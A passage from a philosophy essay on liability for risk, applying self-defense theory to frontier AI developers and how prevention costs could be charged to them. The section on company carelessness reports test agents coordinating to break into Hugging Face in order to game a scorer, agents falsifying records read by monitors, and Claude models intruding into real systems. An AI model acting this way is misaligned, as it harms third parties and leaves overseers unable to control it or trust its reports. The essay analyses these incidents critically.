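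However, Frowe thinks that someone who takes a risk becomes liable to force only when the risk is about to turn into harm. The pedestrian may not blow up a car merely because driving is slightly dangerous. So the internalization model can explain why a company should not impose a risk it cannot cover, and why others may reasonably demand that it first show it has the money. It does not directly show that anyone may collect the money before a disaster.

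The risk-liability theory goes further. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, argues that we each have a right that other people not impose risks of harm on us. Since everybody who drives or turns on a gas stove imposes some risk, McCarthy allows that people may sometimes infringe this right. If you are away on vacation and I need a little of your medicine to save my life, I may take it, though I will owe you for it. Similarly, a small benefit is enough to justify imposing a very small risk, and larger risks require larger benefits. Imposing the worst risks, such as by exposing people to high levels of radiation, normally requires their consent.

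On this theory, the wrong is exposing people to risk, which is certain even when the harm is not. If a company is imposing a risk on the public today, it is already doing what calls for compensation, so something like Karhu's condition is met. McCarthy describes two ways of paying. Under the Direct Payment Rule, the person who imposes the risk pays for it immediately. In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, Handfield and Pisciotta give the example of someone who bears a 1 in 10 chance of losing $100 and would get $10. Under the Natural Lottery Rule, the person exposed to the risk is guaranteed full compensation if the harm occurs and gets nothing otherwise. McCarthy thinks the guarantee fully compensates her for bearing the risk, because she is no worse off whatever happens.

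He thinks the guarantee is the better rule for most risks. If the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000, direct payment would require ten thousand times as many payments, and someone would have to find out who had been exposed and how large the risk was. The guarantee only requires knowing who injured whom. This explains why people do not normally pay for near misses, and why the nine careful hikers do not have to pay.

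But a guarantee is worth something only if someone will honor it. Handfield and Pisciotta defend McCarthy's theory with a case McCarthy calls Incurable Cancer. Scientists accidentally expose a hospital visitor to radiation, which slightly raises her chance of getting a fatal cancer. If a court waits to see whether she gets it, no sum of money is likely to make up for her death. It would be easier to compensate her now for the risk, perhaps with the amount she would have accepted beforehand to take it. A catastrophe caused by AI would raise the same difficulty for far more people, and the company might not survive to pay their heirs. The theory therefore supports charging in advance when the guarantee would fail, which is close to Soares's reasoning about apocalypse insurance.

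A payment charged in advance, though, depends entirely on the probability of harm, which nobody had to know under the guarantee. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry raises a deeper worry about whether such a probability exists at all. If the laws of physics already determine whether a gun will fire, then a Russian roulette player whose gun doesn't fire never had any chance of killing anyone. Handfield and Pisciotta answer that imposing a risk can be a wrong without being a harm, and that its wrongness depends on the probability a reasonable person would have calculated from the evidence at the time. This seems right for roulette, where everyone can count the chambers, but it would help much less with a new technology if reasonable people who looked at the same evidence gave estimates that differed by a factor of a hundred.

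They also suggest a rule for cases where many people impose risks on each other. Everyone pays for the expected harm they create, but only people who are injured receive the money. If ten drivers each impose a 5 percent chance of a $200 injury on each of the other nine, every driver owes nine payments of $10. Several AI companies could pay into a fund this way without anyone having to predict which of them would cause an accident.

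These payments make people safer only by discouraging the risk. To justify charging for prevention, we need McCarthy's remarks about self-defense. He thinks others may use force to stop a person from imposing a risk if imposing it would impermissibly infringe someone's rights, as long as the force is proportionate to the risk. They may not use force to stop your neighbor from using his gas stove, because he is permitted to use it. If a risk is impermissible, charging the person who imposes it for the cost of prevention is a mild form of defense against the exposure itself, so nobody has to show that a disaster is coming.

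### How large the bill could be

Suppose a company's model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. The expected number of deaths is 100. If we value each life at $10 million, removing the risk is worth $1 billion, and halving it is worth $500 million.

A wrongdoer may owe more than prevention is worth to the people in danger. Karhu considers someone who has wrongfully done $1,000 of damage and can get the money to the owner only by paying $100 in bank fees. The wrongdoer can hardly complain about paying $1,100. But there is a limit. If I carelessly break your mailbox and could pay for a new one only by selling a kidney, almost nobody would say I have to sell it.

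To find the limit, Karhu suggests looking at what we already believe about self-defense. Perhaps you may break an attacker's leg to stop him from breaking your wrist, but you may not break both his legs. By the symmetry, he would then be liable to pay compensation that costs him at least as much as one broken leg and less than two. This gives a range rather than a number, and it is not obvious how to carry it over to a company and a statistical death. But we can write the limit of narrow proportionality as

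limit = *m* × reduction in probability × number of deaths × value of a life

where *m* is the number of dollars of cost that a wrongdoer may have to bear to give the victims a dollar of benefit. If *m* is 2, the company could have to spend up to $2 billion to remove the whole risk. McMahan would make *m* larger for a more culpable company, while Quong would make it depend on the importance of the rights at stake. For a blameless company, Bazargan's view suggests a figure well below 1.

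Necessity usually further reduces what a liable person can be made to bear. It involves a trade-off between how likely a measure is to work and how much harm it does, so it can require a measure that is slightly less likely to work. People often take necessity to require the least harmful of the measures that are most likely to work, but McMahan, in *The Limits of Self-Defense*, thinks this is too simple. In his example, ten culpable people are about to kill 100 innocent ones. A rescuer could kill all ten, with a 99 percent chance of saving everybody. Or she could kill just one of them and be certain to save the 100, but this would also kill two bystanders. McMahan thinks she should accept the 99 percent chance.

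He proposes a method for making the trade-off. Take the least harmful measure as the default, and then ask whether the extra harm of a stronger measure is proportionate to the extra protection. Here is how it might work for the imaginary company, with invented costs:

| Measure | Total cost to the company | Expected deaths averted | Extra cost over the row above | Value of extra deaths averted | Extra cost per $1 of extra benefit |
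|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better safeguards | $100 million | 60 | $100 million | $600 million | $0.17 |
| Safeguards and a delay | $500 million | 90 | $400 million | $300 million | $1.33 |
| Abandoning the model | $3 billion | 100 | $2.5 billion | $100 million | $25 |

Even an innocent company could hardly object to the cost of the safeguards. The delay costs the company more than it is worth to everybody else, so others can insist on it only if *m* is at least 1.33. If there were no other way to remove the risk, abandoning the model would cost three times what doing so is worth to everybody else, and some people would hold a wrongdoer liable for that. But since the delay is available, abandonment would prevent ten more expected deaths for an additional $2.5 billion, so others could insist on it only if *m* were at least 25.

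Karhu describes a parallel case in which a wrongdoer could give up 40 units of well-being to provide his victim with 10, or give up 10 to provide her with 9. If the first option were the only one, he might be liable to give up the 40. Since he also has the second, it may be too much to ask him to give up another 30 units to provide her with one more. Karhu adds that a person may also owe less if the sacrifice would leave him very badly off, which is more relevant to an employee who loses her job than to a rich investor.

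The result depends heavily on the probability of disaster. If it is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, the last step prevents 1,000 expected deaths, valued at $10 billion, for the same cost of $2.5 billion. The company would then have to abandon the model even if its losses counted as much as anyone else's.

The table includes only the company's own losses. If the delay also kept a useful medical tool from patients, the patients' losses would fall under wide proportionality and would count in full, however culpable the company was. Steel has a similar worry about making doctors pay for their mistakes. If this leads doctors to practice defensively and gives many patients worse care, he thinks it could be wrong for courts to enforce the debt, even though the doctors owe it.

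### Adding up tiny risks

The $1 billion figure depends on adding together very small risks to a very large number of people. Suppose all eight billion people are equally likely to be among the million who would die. Each person then has about a 1 in 80 million chance of dying, a risk valued at 12.5 cents if a life is valued at $10 million. If these small claims cannot be added together, nobody has a complaint worth more than 12.5 cents, and it is hard to see how anyone could demand a delay costing $500 million.

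McCarthy gives an example in favor of adding them. A man wants to get rid of a noxious chemical without paying for safe disposal. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbor will bear a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people will each bear a 1 in 1,000,000 risk. McCarthy thinks that if it is wrong to use the pond, it is also wrong to use the river for the same benefit. The natural explanation is that the rights of the million people combine. Someone who looked only at the largest individual risk would prefer the river, even though it produces a hundred thousand times as many expected deaths.

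Some philosophers would say instead that we have rights only against high risks. McCarthy objects that it is unclear where to draw the line, and that if it falls between the two risks in his example, pouring the chemical into the river would infringe nobody's rights. He does not regard the example as decisive, because he admits that philosophers have no settled theory of how claims combine. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, suggests that the problem comes from how we think about risk. He distinguishes risk as probability from risk as normalcy, roughly how far events would have to depart from their normal course for the harm to occur. On the second view, multiplying a probability by a number of deaths may not measure what people have a right against.

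If claims can't be added together, the company's loss must also be divided among its investors. A $500 million loss shared by a million investors is $500 each. If the danger were concentrated on a single city of a million people, each resident would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, valued at $1,000, and the delay would remove $900 of that. Each resident would then have more at stake than each investor. If the same danger were spread over the whole world, the delay would be worth about 11 cents to each person, and each investor would have more at stake. The number of expected deaths is the same in both cases, so it would be odd if the company could avoid the cost of the delay by endangering more people.

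It may be better to consider what happens if the disaster occurs and a million people die. Someone who thinks that no number of headaches could outweigh a death can still think that a million deaths are worse than one, and can then discount the total because the disaster is unlikely. This approach doesn't require adding up tiny claims. But nobody can identify in advance the people who would have the large claims, so the approach will not satisfy those who think a company must justify itself to each person as things stand before the disaster.

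### How much a wrongdoer's losses count

Even if the company is liable for the $500 million, someone deciding whether to impose the cost needs to know whether the company's loss counts fully, partly or not at all.

Two of McMahan's examples narrow this down. In the first, a victim can stop a murderer by breaking either his arm or a bystander's finger. She should break his arm, though that is the greater injury, so his losses seem to count for less than the bystander's. In the second, she can stop him by either killing him or giving a bystander a painful bruise. This time she should choose the bruise. If the murderer's losses counted for nothing, killing him would be better than bruising an innocent person, and it clearly is not.

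McMahan distinguishes liability from desert. Many people think that if someone deserves to suffer, his suffering is good in itself. Someone who is liable should bear a harm only because otherwise it will fall on somebody else, and it may always be regrettable that he bears it. This suggests that the money a wrongdoer loses still counts as a cost, even when taking it doesn't wrong him.

The discount is related to *m*. Suppose a dollar lost by a liable person counts as *w* ordinary dollars, and it is right to impose a cost whenever the benefit exceeds the discounted cost. Then the most he can owe for each dollar of benefit is 1/*w*. Someone who agrees that the wrongdoer should pay $1,100 to give the victim $1,000 has to set *w* at about 0.91 or lower. Someone who agrees that he should give up 40 units to provide 10 has to set it at 0.25 or lower. At 0.25, protecting the dam village by suing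 the owner costs the equivalent of $300,000, which is the charity's $50,000 plus a quarter of the owner's $1 million. That is much less than the $1 million for the flood village, but six times what the charity itself pays.

This calculation assumes that proportionality means weighing discounted losses. Quong explains necessity without a discount. He thinks that a victim has to choose gentler means because even her attacker has a claim to easy rescue, and that this claim ends when the rescue would burden her too much. On his view, she may push her attacker off a ledge rather than break her own arm because nobody has to break an arm to spare someone else a broken leg. That explanation would not give a charity a reason to treat the attacker's losses as less important when it compares projects.

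Steel thinks that courts already discount a culpable defendant's losses to some extent. English courts sometimes award damages instead of an injunction when the injury to the claimant is small, money would adequately compensate it, and the injunction would be oppressive. Steel notes that judges refuse the injunction only if it would harm the defendant much more than it would benefit the claimant, because the defendant is violating the claimant's rights. He adds that courts have counted culpability against landowners when deciding whether to order them to protect a neighbor's land. These decisions support a discount but don't establish its size.

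Any discount on the costs to a liable party must apply only up to the amount of its liability. If a company is liable for $500 million and a regulator imposes $700 million, the last $200 million should count in full. Discounted harms can also add up when there are many wrongdoers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the puzzle of whether one victim may kill any number of culpable attackers to save her own life. If we compare her with each attacker separately, there seems to be no limit to how many she may kill. Many people find this hard to accept, and one response is that when there are many attackers, their deaths together outweigh the justification for killing them, even though they are liable.

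The same entry has a case closer to a donor's choice. A rescuer has time to save either Alice or Vicky. She can save Alice only by killing Alice's attacker, while a loud noise will scare off Vicky's. It seems that the rescuer should save Vicky, even though Alice's attacker is liable and killing him would not wrong him. If so, a charity should prefer a village it can protect for $50,000 without hurting anybody to one it can protect for $50,000 plus $1 million from a negligent owner. According to *Necessity and Other-Defence*, the necessity condition applies only to the choice between ways of pursuing one defensive aim, not to the choice between aims. But a charity can accept this and still think that the owner's loss is a reason to prefer the first village.

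### Lawful means and the limits on force

The philosophy of self-defense does not justify violence against AI companies or the people who work for them. Liability is always to a particular cost, so the fact that a company owes $500 million for prevention does not show that anyone may hurt its engineers. Similarly, the cabin owner may charge the backpacker for the furniture but may not shut him out in the snow. Steel points out that taking money is usually much easier to justify than injuring someone, because money matters less and because compensation hardly ever requires an injury.

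Necessity also favors courts over private force. Steel thinks that if two ways of enforcing a right are equally effective, but one has a much smaller risk of error, we should use that one. Courts hear both sides before they act, and their orders are less likely to lead to disorder that injures other people. He cites an English case in which the judges refused to let a property owner settle a dispute about a garage wall by demolishing it herself. There was no emergency, demolition would have been out of all proportion to the damage she had suffered, and the questions of law and fact were difficult, though much less so than those about AI risk.

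*Necessity and Other-Defence* adds that we should count the options of everyone who could stop the threat. The paper returns to the careful driver whose car is heading for a pedestrian, but now a rescuer can and will puncture the tires with a spike strip, which would only injure the driver. The pedestrian may not throw his grenade, even though it is his own only means of stopping the car, because the aim is to stop it with as little harm as possible. Likewise, if a court or regulator can and will reduce a danger by ordering a company to spend money, a more harmful act by someone else is unnecessary.

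The paper makes an exception for a victim who cannot know whether help will come. This exception is meant for a person under attack who has a defense that would work, not for someone who has lost faith in governments and wants to justify violence against AI developers. McMahan argues that nobody can be liable to a harm that would be ineffective, and injuring one researcher would leave the company's models, other staff and competitors in place. Frowe would add that force is justified only against a risk that is about to become a harm. Attacks would also endanger people who are not liable to any harm.

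Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, argues that culpable aggressors lose certain rights even against unnecessary defense, so some unnecessary measures would not wrong them. But he treats whether such measures are justified as a separate question.

Necessity limits lawful measures too. A campaign group that could get a dangerous model fixed with a $100 million order should not ask a court to close the company merely because closing it would also work. If the group has good evidence that the company would evade the order, the order is less likely to succeed, and the case for a harsher measure is stronger.

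## Whether frontier AI developers meet the conditions

The questions about the dam owner's knowledge, care, excuses and causal role also apply to frontier developers. There is plenty of public evidence about what their leaders knew, but less about how careful they were. The size of the risk is hardest to establish, because even outside experts who have read a company's internal documents are unsure of it.

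### What company leaders foresaw

Elon Musk and Sam Altman were both warning about AI before they had an AI company. In November 2026, four advocacy groups asked a California court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, through which Musk now develops AI. The groups' lawyers collected statements by the companies and their leaders in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, with a source for each:

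| Speaker | Date | Statement | Source the lawyers cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | October 2014 | Developing AI is like "summoning the demon" | CBS News |
| Altman, now head of OpenAI | February 2015 | Superhuman AI is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | His own blog |
| Musk | April 2023 | AI could cause "civilization destruction" | CNN |
| Google DeepMind | April 2025 | AI that matches humans could arrive by 2030 and could "permanently destroy humanity" | Fortune, reporting on a company paper |
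| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | September 2025 | There is about a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" | Yahoo News |

The lawyers also quote Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who mentions cyberattacks, biological risks and the need to keep control of superintelligence. The lawyers had good reason to pick alarming remarks, but Musk and Altman made the earliest of those quoted before they helped found OpenAI in December 2015, so neither can claim to have discovered the danger only afterwards.

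It is less clear exactly what the leaders foresaw. Amodei's 25 percent estimate covers everything that companies and governments might do with AI for years to come, so it is little evidence of the risk from testing one model on one day. McMahan would not need anything more specific, but Ferzan would need to know what the people who approved a particular test believed about it.

Some critics suspect that developers' warnings that their products might kill everyone are advertising. If so, the developers may not have had the beliefs that would make them reckless. But having given those warnings, they could not plausibly claim that it never occurred to them to check whether the products were dangerous.

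Anthropic has also given more specific warnings. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes a series of break-ins by the company's models partly to the models' "motivated reasoning" and their willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. The company says it had already described both problems in its system cards, the reports it publishes on new models. *AI #193*, an issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter (2026), quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. So Anthropic, at least, foresaw both the type of misbehavior and how quickly its models might become more capable.

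### How careful they were

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs much of the attack from the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

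OpenAI had given the agents a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The test's designers had mistakenly included some impossible tasks. While looking for ways to cheat, agents given those tasks discovered that they could leave messages for each other. About 1,200 agents used a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They did so even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

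Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the records that the investigators evaluated. This is worrying because a monitor that reads falsified records may miss what happened. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR and similar groups have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

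California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, for public nuisance and unfair business practices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed protections during testing and "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing.

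No court has ruled on any of these allegations. We also can't conclude much from the 80 incidents until we know how serious they were and when OpenAI learned of them. If OpenAI knew about many of them before July, it had plenty of warning. If it found most of them afterwards by searching old records, they are better evidence of poor monitoring than of recklessness.

Johnson asked OpenAI for comment, but it had not answered the allegations when his article appeared. According to *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026), the company announced on the day of the lawsuit that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release. OpenAI's own earlier report on the Hugging Face attack drew partly on the investigation by Wijk and colleagues.

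The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation, whereas Wijk and colleagues found the company "very forthcoming". OpenAI gave them over a thousand unredacted records and invited them back twice when they pointed out gaps. Both accounts could be true, since a company can cooperate with researchers it invited while obstructing a prosecutor. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the researchers' report. The researchers also admit that, while drafting it, they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in.

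*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got into other people's computer systems during tests. An outside partner had built the tests and accidentally connected them to the internet, while Claude had been told it was in a simulation. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records, and later found a fourth that the search had missed. It then scanned 481 million records, found nothing else as severe, and notified everyone affected.

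A different test went wrong at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. This time the institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet. Anthropic has accepted that the incidents reflect "a failure of operational security" as well as problems with the models.

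Other companies have probably had similar trouble. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

This seems good evidence that developers have been careless about containing their agents, but it is weaker evidence that they are risking a catastrophe. The break-ins are like leaks in the dam, which show that the owner has neglected the wall but not how many people would drown if it gave way. We should also be careful about ranking companies by the number of incidents they report, because a company that searches 481 million records will find more incidents than a company that doesn't search.

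### How dangerous the models are now

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the risk of misalignment in the company's own models, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models probably cannot hide dangerous abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder forms. It admits that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that abilities may change suddenly as models grow. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its automated screening for chemical and biological dangers.

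In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the assessment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

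Frontier developers are making their models more capable as fast as they can, so the reason METR gives for low risk will get weaker. An inspector might similarly tell the village that it is safe this month because the reservoir is half empty, which is good news for the villagers but a poor defense for an owner who is filling the reservoir.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), supports this worry. It examined the danger that AI will speed up AI research itself. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. METR had extensive access to private data for this work, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence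 METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders therefore have to take METR's judgment partly on trust.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks that would be a mistake, because METR has close social ties to AI companies, too few staff and no authority over Anthropic. The October review also relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions. These are good reasons to suspect METR of being too kind, but not to discount its criticisms.

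A low risk can still justify expensive safeguards. If "low" means a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, a company would be obliged to spend $100 million on safeguards that would avert 60 expected deaths. If it means 1 in 10 million, eliminating the entire risk would be worth only $1 million at $10 million a life, so nobody could demand that the company spend $100 million. The evidence supports making developers pay for cheap precautions, such as keeping agents off the internet, much more strongly than it supports making them abandon their current models. The case for expensive measures depends more on the models they are about to build.

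### Excuses and justifications

Developers most often defend themselves by pointing to the benefits of AI, but a benefit justifies a risk only if we would lose the benefit by avoiding the risk. Even the California Attorney General, while suing OpenAI, grants that AI could produce scientific breakthroughs, economic growth and better defenses against cyberattacks. Suppose a model will do $10 billion of good, and its developer could contain it properly during testing for $100 million. The $10 billion may be an excellent reason to build the model, but it doesn't justify skipping the containment, since the public would get the benefits either way. Benefits are a better argument against delay, though the public would usually lose only six months of benefits from a six-month delay.

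Steel's question about whose interests make a risk permissible also applies to AI developers. A developer that sells a medical tool is partly like the ambulance driver, because it serves patients, and partly like the woman on her way to the cinema, because it also earns a great deal of money. On Steel's suggestion, it might have to pay for the harm it causes in pursuing its own interests, even if it was justified in building the tool.

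Anthropic can also claim a safety motive. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz) lists a section of the company's Risk Report on the benefits of operating at the frontier. In September 2026, Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as employees. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits the company with taking bold stands, sometimes at substantial cost, and with a relatively strong safety culture that Mowshowitz still considers inadequate.

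A good motive plausibly makes a company less culpable, which on McMahan's view would reduce what it owes. But wanting to make AI safer cannot excuse leaving agents unmonitored with access to sensitive resources, one of the lapses on Mowshowitz's list, just as driving an ambulance does not excuse failing to check the brakes. And if Anthropic is wrong that its presence at the frontier makes the world safer, Clark would say that it can still be liable despite its mistake.

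A company cannot excuse building a model by claiming that a rival would build it anyway, but if the claim is true, charging one company for prevention may improve safety less than it otherwise would.

Honest disagreement about the size of the risk is a better excuse, but it does not justify acting on the most convenient estimate. Suppose three equally credible experts put the chance of killing a million people at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Their estimates imply 1,000, 100 and 10 expected deaths, for an average of 370. A company that relied on the middle estimate would understate the expected deaths by a factor of almost four. Adding a fourth expert who thinks there is no risk would lower the average only to about 278. A company might reasonably trust some experts more than others, but it would need a reason other than the expense of acting on the higher estimates.

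A company also can't rely on having found no danger unless it has looked for one. If METR is right that Anthropic's methods might miss a higher risk, Anthropic's sincere belief that the risk is low excuses it less than it would if the methods were reliable.

Developers may also say that the law lets them train these models. This defense is stronger if a company has relied in good faith on a regulator's standards, just as an owner might rely on an inspector's certificate. It is weaker if regulators know much less about the models than the company does, or if the company has influenced the rules. Mowshowitz discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that he thinks might have been worse than no bill, because it would have displaced so much state law. Even when the defense applies, legal permission to train a model doesn't cover letting it break into Hugging Face.

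### Who is liable inside and around a company

California named OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its main company in the lawsuit, along with a hundred placeholders for defendants it might identify later. It named no executives. Suing the companies is the easiest way to collect money, but a company's money ultimately belongs to particular people, who are not equally responsible for the risk.

Executives seem the most responsible, since they usually know the most, make the decisions and gain a lot if things go well. A chief executive who has publicly called AI a threat to humanity and then approves a test in an environment he knows is leaky would be liable on every account discussed so far. Directors who knew about the leaks and did nothing are in much the same position, since they have the power to stop him. Directors who never asked are negligent, so Tadros could hold them liable to bear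 part of the cost, while Ferzan would not.

Employees vary more in whether they meet the conditions. If an engineer disables an alarm and a researcher at the same company spends months trying to get it fixed, only the engineer has done something that makes her liable in Ferzan's sense. Tadros might add that both owe something because they draw salaries from a dangerous business, as the employee of the murderous charity did. On Bazargan's view, what each owes would depend on her percentage of the responsibility. Working out these percentages for thousands of employees would be hopeless, which is a good practical reason to charge the company instead.

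Shareholders provide the money and receive the profits. Many of them were also warned, since Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that a catastrophe might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. Anyone who buys shares after reading that knowingly takes on the risk. But a teacher whose pension fund owns a few shares may not know that she is an investor, and could not change the company's behavior if she did. The best argument for letting her lose some of her investment is that she would have shared in the gains, which is a reason to limit her loss to what she put in.

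It is harder to say whether chip makers and cloud companies are liable. Their causal contribution is large, because nobody could train a frontier model without them, but they sell the same products to hospitals and film studios. A company that sells cement to the dam owner is not normally liable for his neglect. It might become liable if it knew the dam was about to fail and sold him the cement to raise it higher. A cloud provider that can see a customer's agents escaping, and can switch them off, is closer to this second case than a chip maker that shipped its products a year earlier. A supplier that owns part of the developer also has a shareholder's liability.

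Other parties also contributed to the incidents. The designers of OpenAI's hacking test accidentally included impossible tasks, and the attack grew out of the agents' efforts to cheat on them. The designers could hardly have expected a faulty task to lead to an attack on another company, so McMahan would probably treat them like the man with the rigged phone and not hold them liable, even though they helped cause the threat. Anthropic's testing partner is more responsible, because keeping a hacking test off the internet is an obvious precaution. Anthropic shares the responsibility, since it could have checked the connection itself. The UK institute knowingly left its test connected to the internet, so it should presumably bear part of the cost of that incident, even though it was testing the model to protect the public.

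### Dividing a shared risk

Developers often don't need to divide the cost of prevention, because each can pay to secure its own tests. But some precautions protect against risks from all developers at once. The California Attorney General argues that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to defend themselves against AI companies' unsafe experiments. If the companies should pay instead, the cost has to be divided among them.

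Suppose hospitals and water companies need $400 million of new defenses against escaped agents. Four developers create the danger, which amounts to 100 expected deaths, and the defenses would remove all of it. At $10 million a life, that is worth $1 billion. Here is what each developer would owe under three rules:

| Developer | Expected deaths from its agents | Equal shares | Shares by contribution | Full liability for each |
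|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | $100 million | $200 million | up to $400 million |
| B | 30 | $100 million | $120 million | up to $400 million |
| C | 15 | $100 million | $60 million | up to $400 million |
| D | 5 | $100 million | $20 million | up to $400 million |

Equal shares are simple because one only has to count the developers. But they are unfair to D, which pays $100 million to remove a risk worth $50 million, while A pays the same to remove a risk worth $500 million. They would also reward mergers. If A and B merged, the three resulting developers would owe about $133 million each, and the merged company would save about $67 million without making anyone safer.

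If costs are shared by contribution, every developer pays 40 cents for each dollar of risk it creates. This seems the fairest rule, but it requires an estimate of each developer's risk. Computing power could be used in place of that estimate, though it would overcharge a large developer that is unusually careful. Counting reported incidents would be worse, because it would give developers a reason not to look for incidents.

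It also leaves a gap if a developer cannot pay. If A goes bankrupt, the hospitals are $200 million short. Under full liability (joint and several liability), the hospitals can demand the whole $400 million from any developer, which can then recover the others' shares from them. If A were bankrupt and B, C and D divided the cost by contribution, they would pay $240 million, $120 million and $40 million, or 80 cents for each dollar of risk they each created. D might object to paying twice its original share, but the hospitals would have a stronger objection to bearing the shortfall, because they created none of the risk.

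This reply is weaker if D is the only developer with any money. D would then pay $400 million for creating a risk worth $50 million. If a wrongdoer has to bear at most $2 of cost for each dollar of risk it creates, D owes no more than $100 million, and someone else has to pay the other $300 million. So it seems reasonable to start by dividing the cost according to contribution, and then to make solvent developers cover the shares of bankrupt ones up to the limit of narrow proportionality.

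Companies' contributions to a disaster cannot always be separated. If a disaster would happen only when agents from companies A and B acted together, removing either company's agents would prevent all of it. Each company could then be said to contribute everything, and each could blame the other. Full liability handles this case better, for the same reason that the helpers who filled the bathtub cannot escape liability by saying that none of them individually made a difference.

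### A careful developer and a careless one

So far the division has ignored blame. Imagine that A follows the best known safety practices and still creates half the risk because its models are the most capable, while D creates its small share by ignoring reports that its agents have escaped. The accounts of liability treat them differently:

| Account | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
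| McMahan | Liable to part of the cost, if the danger was foreseeable | Liable to more, depending on how blameworthy it is |
| Ferzan | Not liable | Liable if it knew about the risk, but not if it failed to notice it |
| Quong | Not liable if building such models carefully does enough good to justify the risk | Liable, because careless development could not be justified as a practice |
| Tadros | Liable to some of the cost, because it causes the threat | Liable to more |
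| Bazargan | Liable up to its percentage of responsibility | Liable up to a larger percentage |
| Burri | Usually not liable, unless a fair public rule makes it pay | Liable if it is to blame |
| Frowe | Must bear the costs of its risks, but cannot be forced to until harm is close | The same, and may lack permission to take the risk at all |

Everyone except Ferzan could hold D liable for negligence alone. California alleges that OpenAI's managers "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. Ferzan would agree that the managers were liable if they ignored the signs, unless they had an excuse. She would probably disagree if they missed them, although she could still ask whether they knew the danger of testing such models without the usual protections.

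It is harder to say whether any developer is careful in the way that A is meant to be. Following the best known practices is enough only if those practices make the risk acceptable. They may have done so for the models of July 2026, though METR's reasoning suggests that the risk was acceptable mostly because the models were limited. If developers build much more capable models before anyone knows how to control them, a company could follow every known practice and still impose an impermissible risk. Quong and Burri would then have no reason to exempt it, however much profit it would have lost by waiting.

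## Who may enforce the duty, and what bystanders still owe

If the dam's owner is liable for the repairs, the villagers below it may presumably make him pay. It is less obvious that a charity may do so for them when none of its staff live below the dam. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that a victim's permission to kill an attacker goes together with a third party's permission to kill him in her defense. This is easy to explain if the attacker is liable, since he then has no more complaint against a rescuer than against the victim. By the same reasoning, a campaign group or a state may make an AI company pay to prevent the risks it imposes. This matters because most of the people a dangerous model puts at risk will never sue.

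### What the victims want

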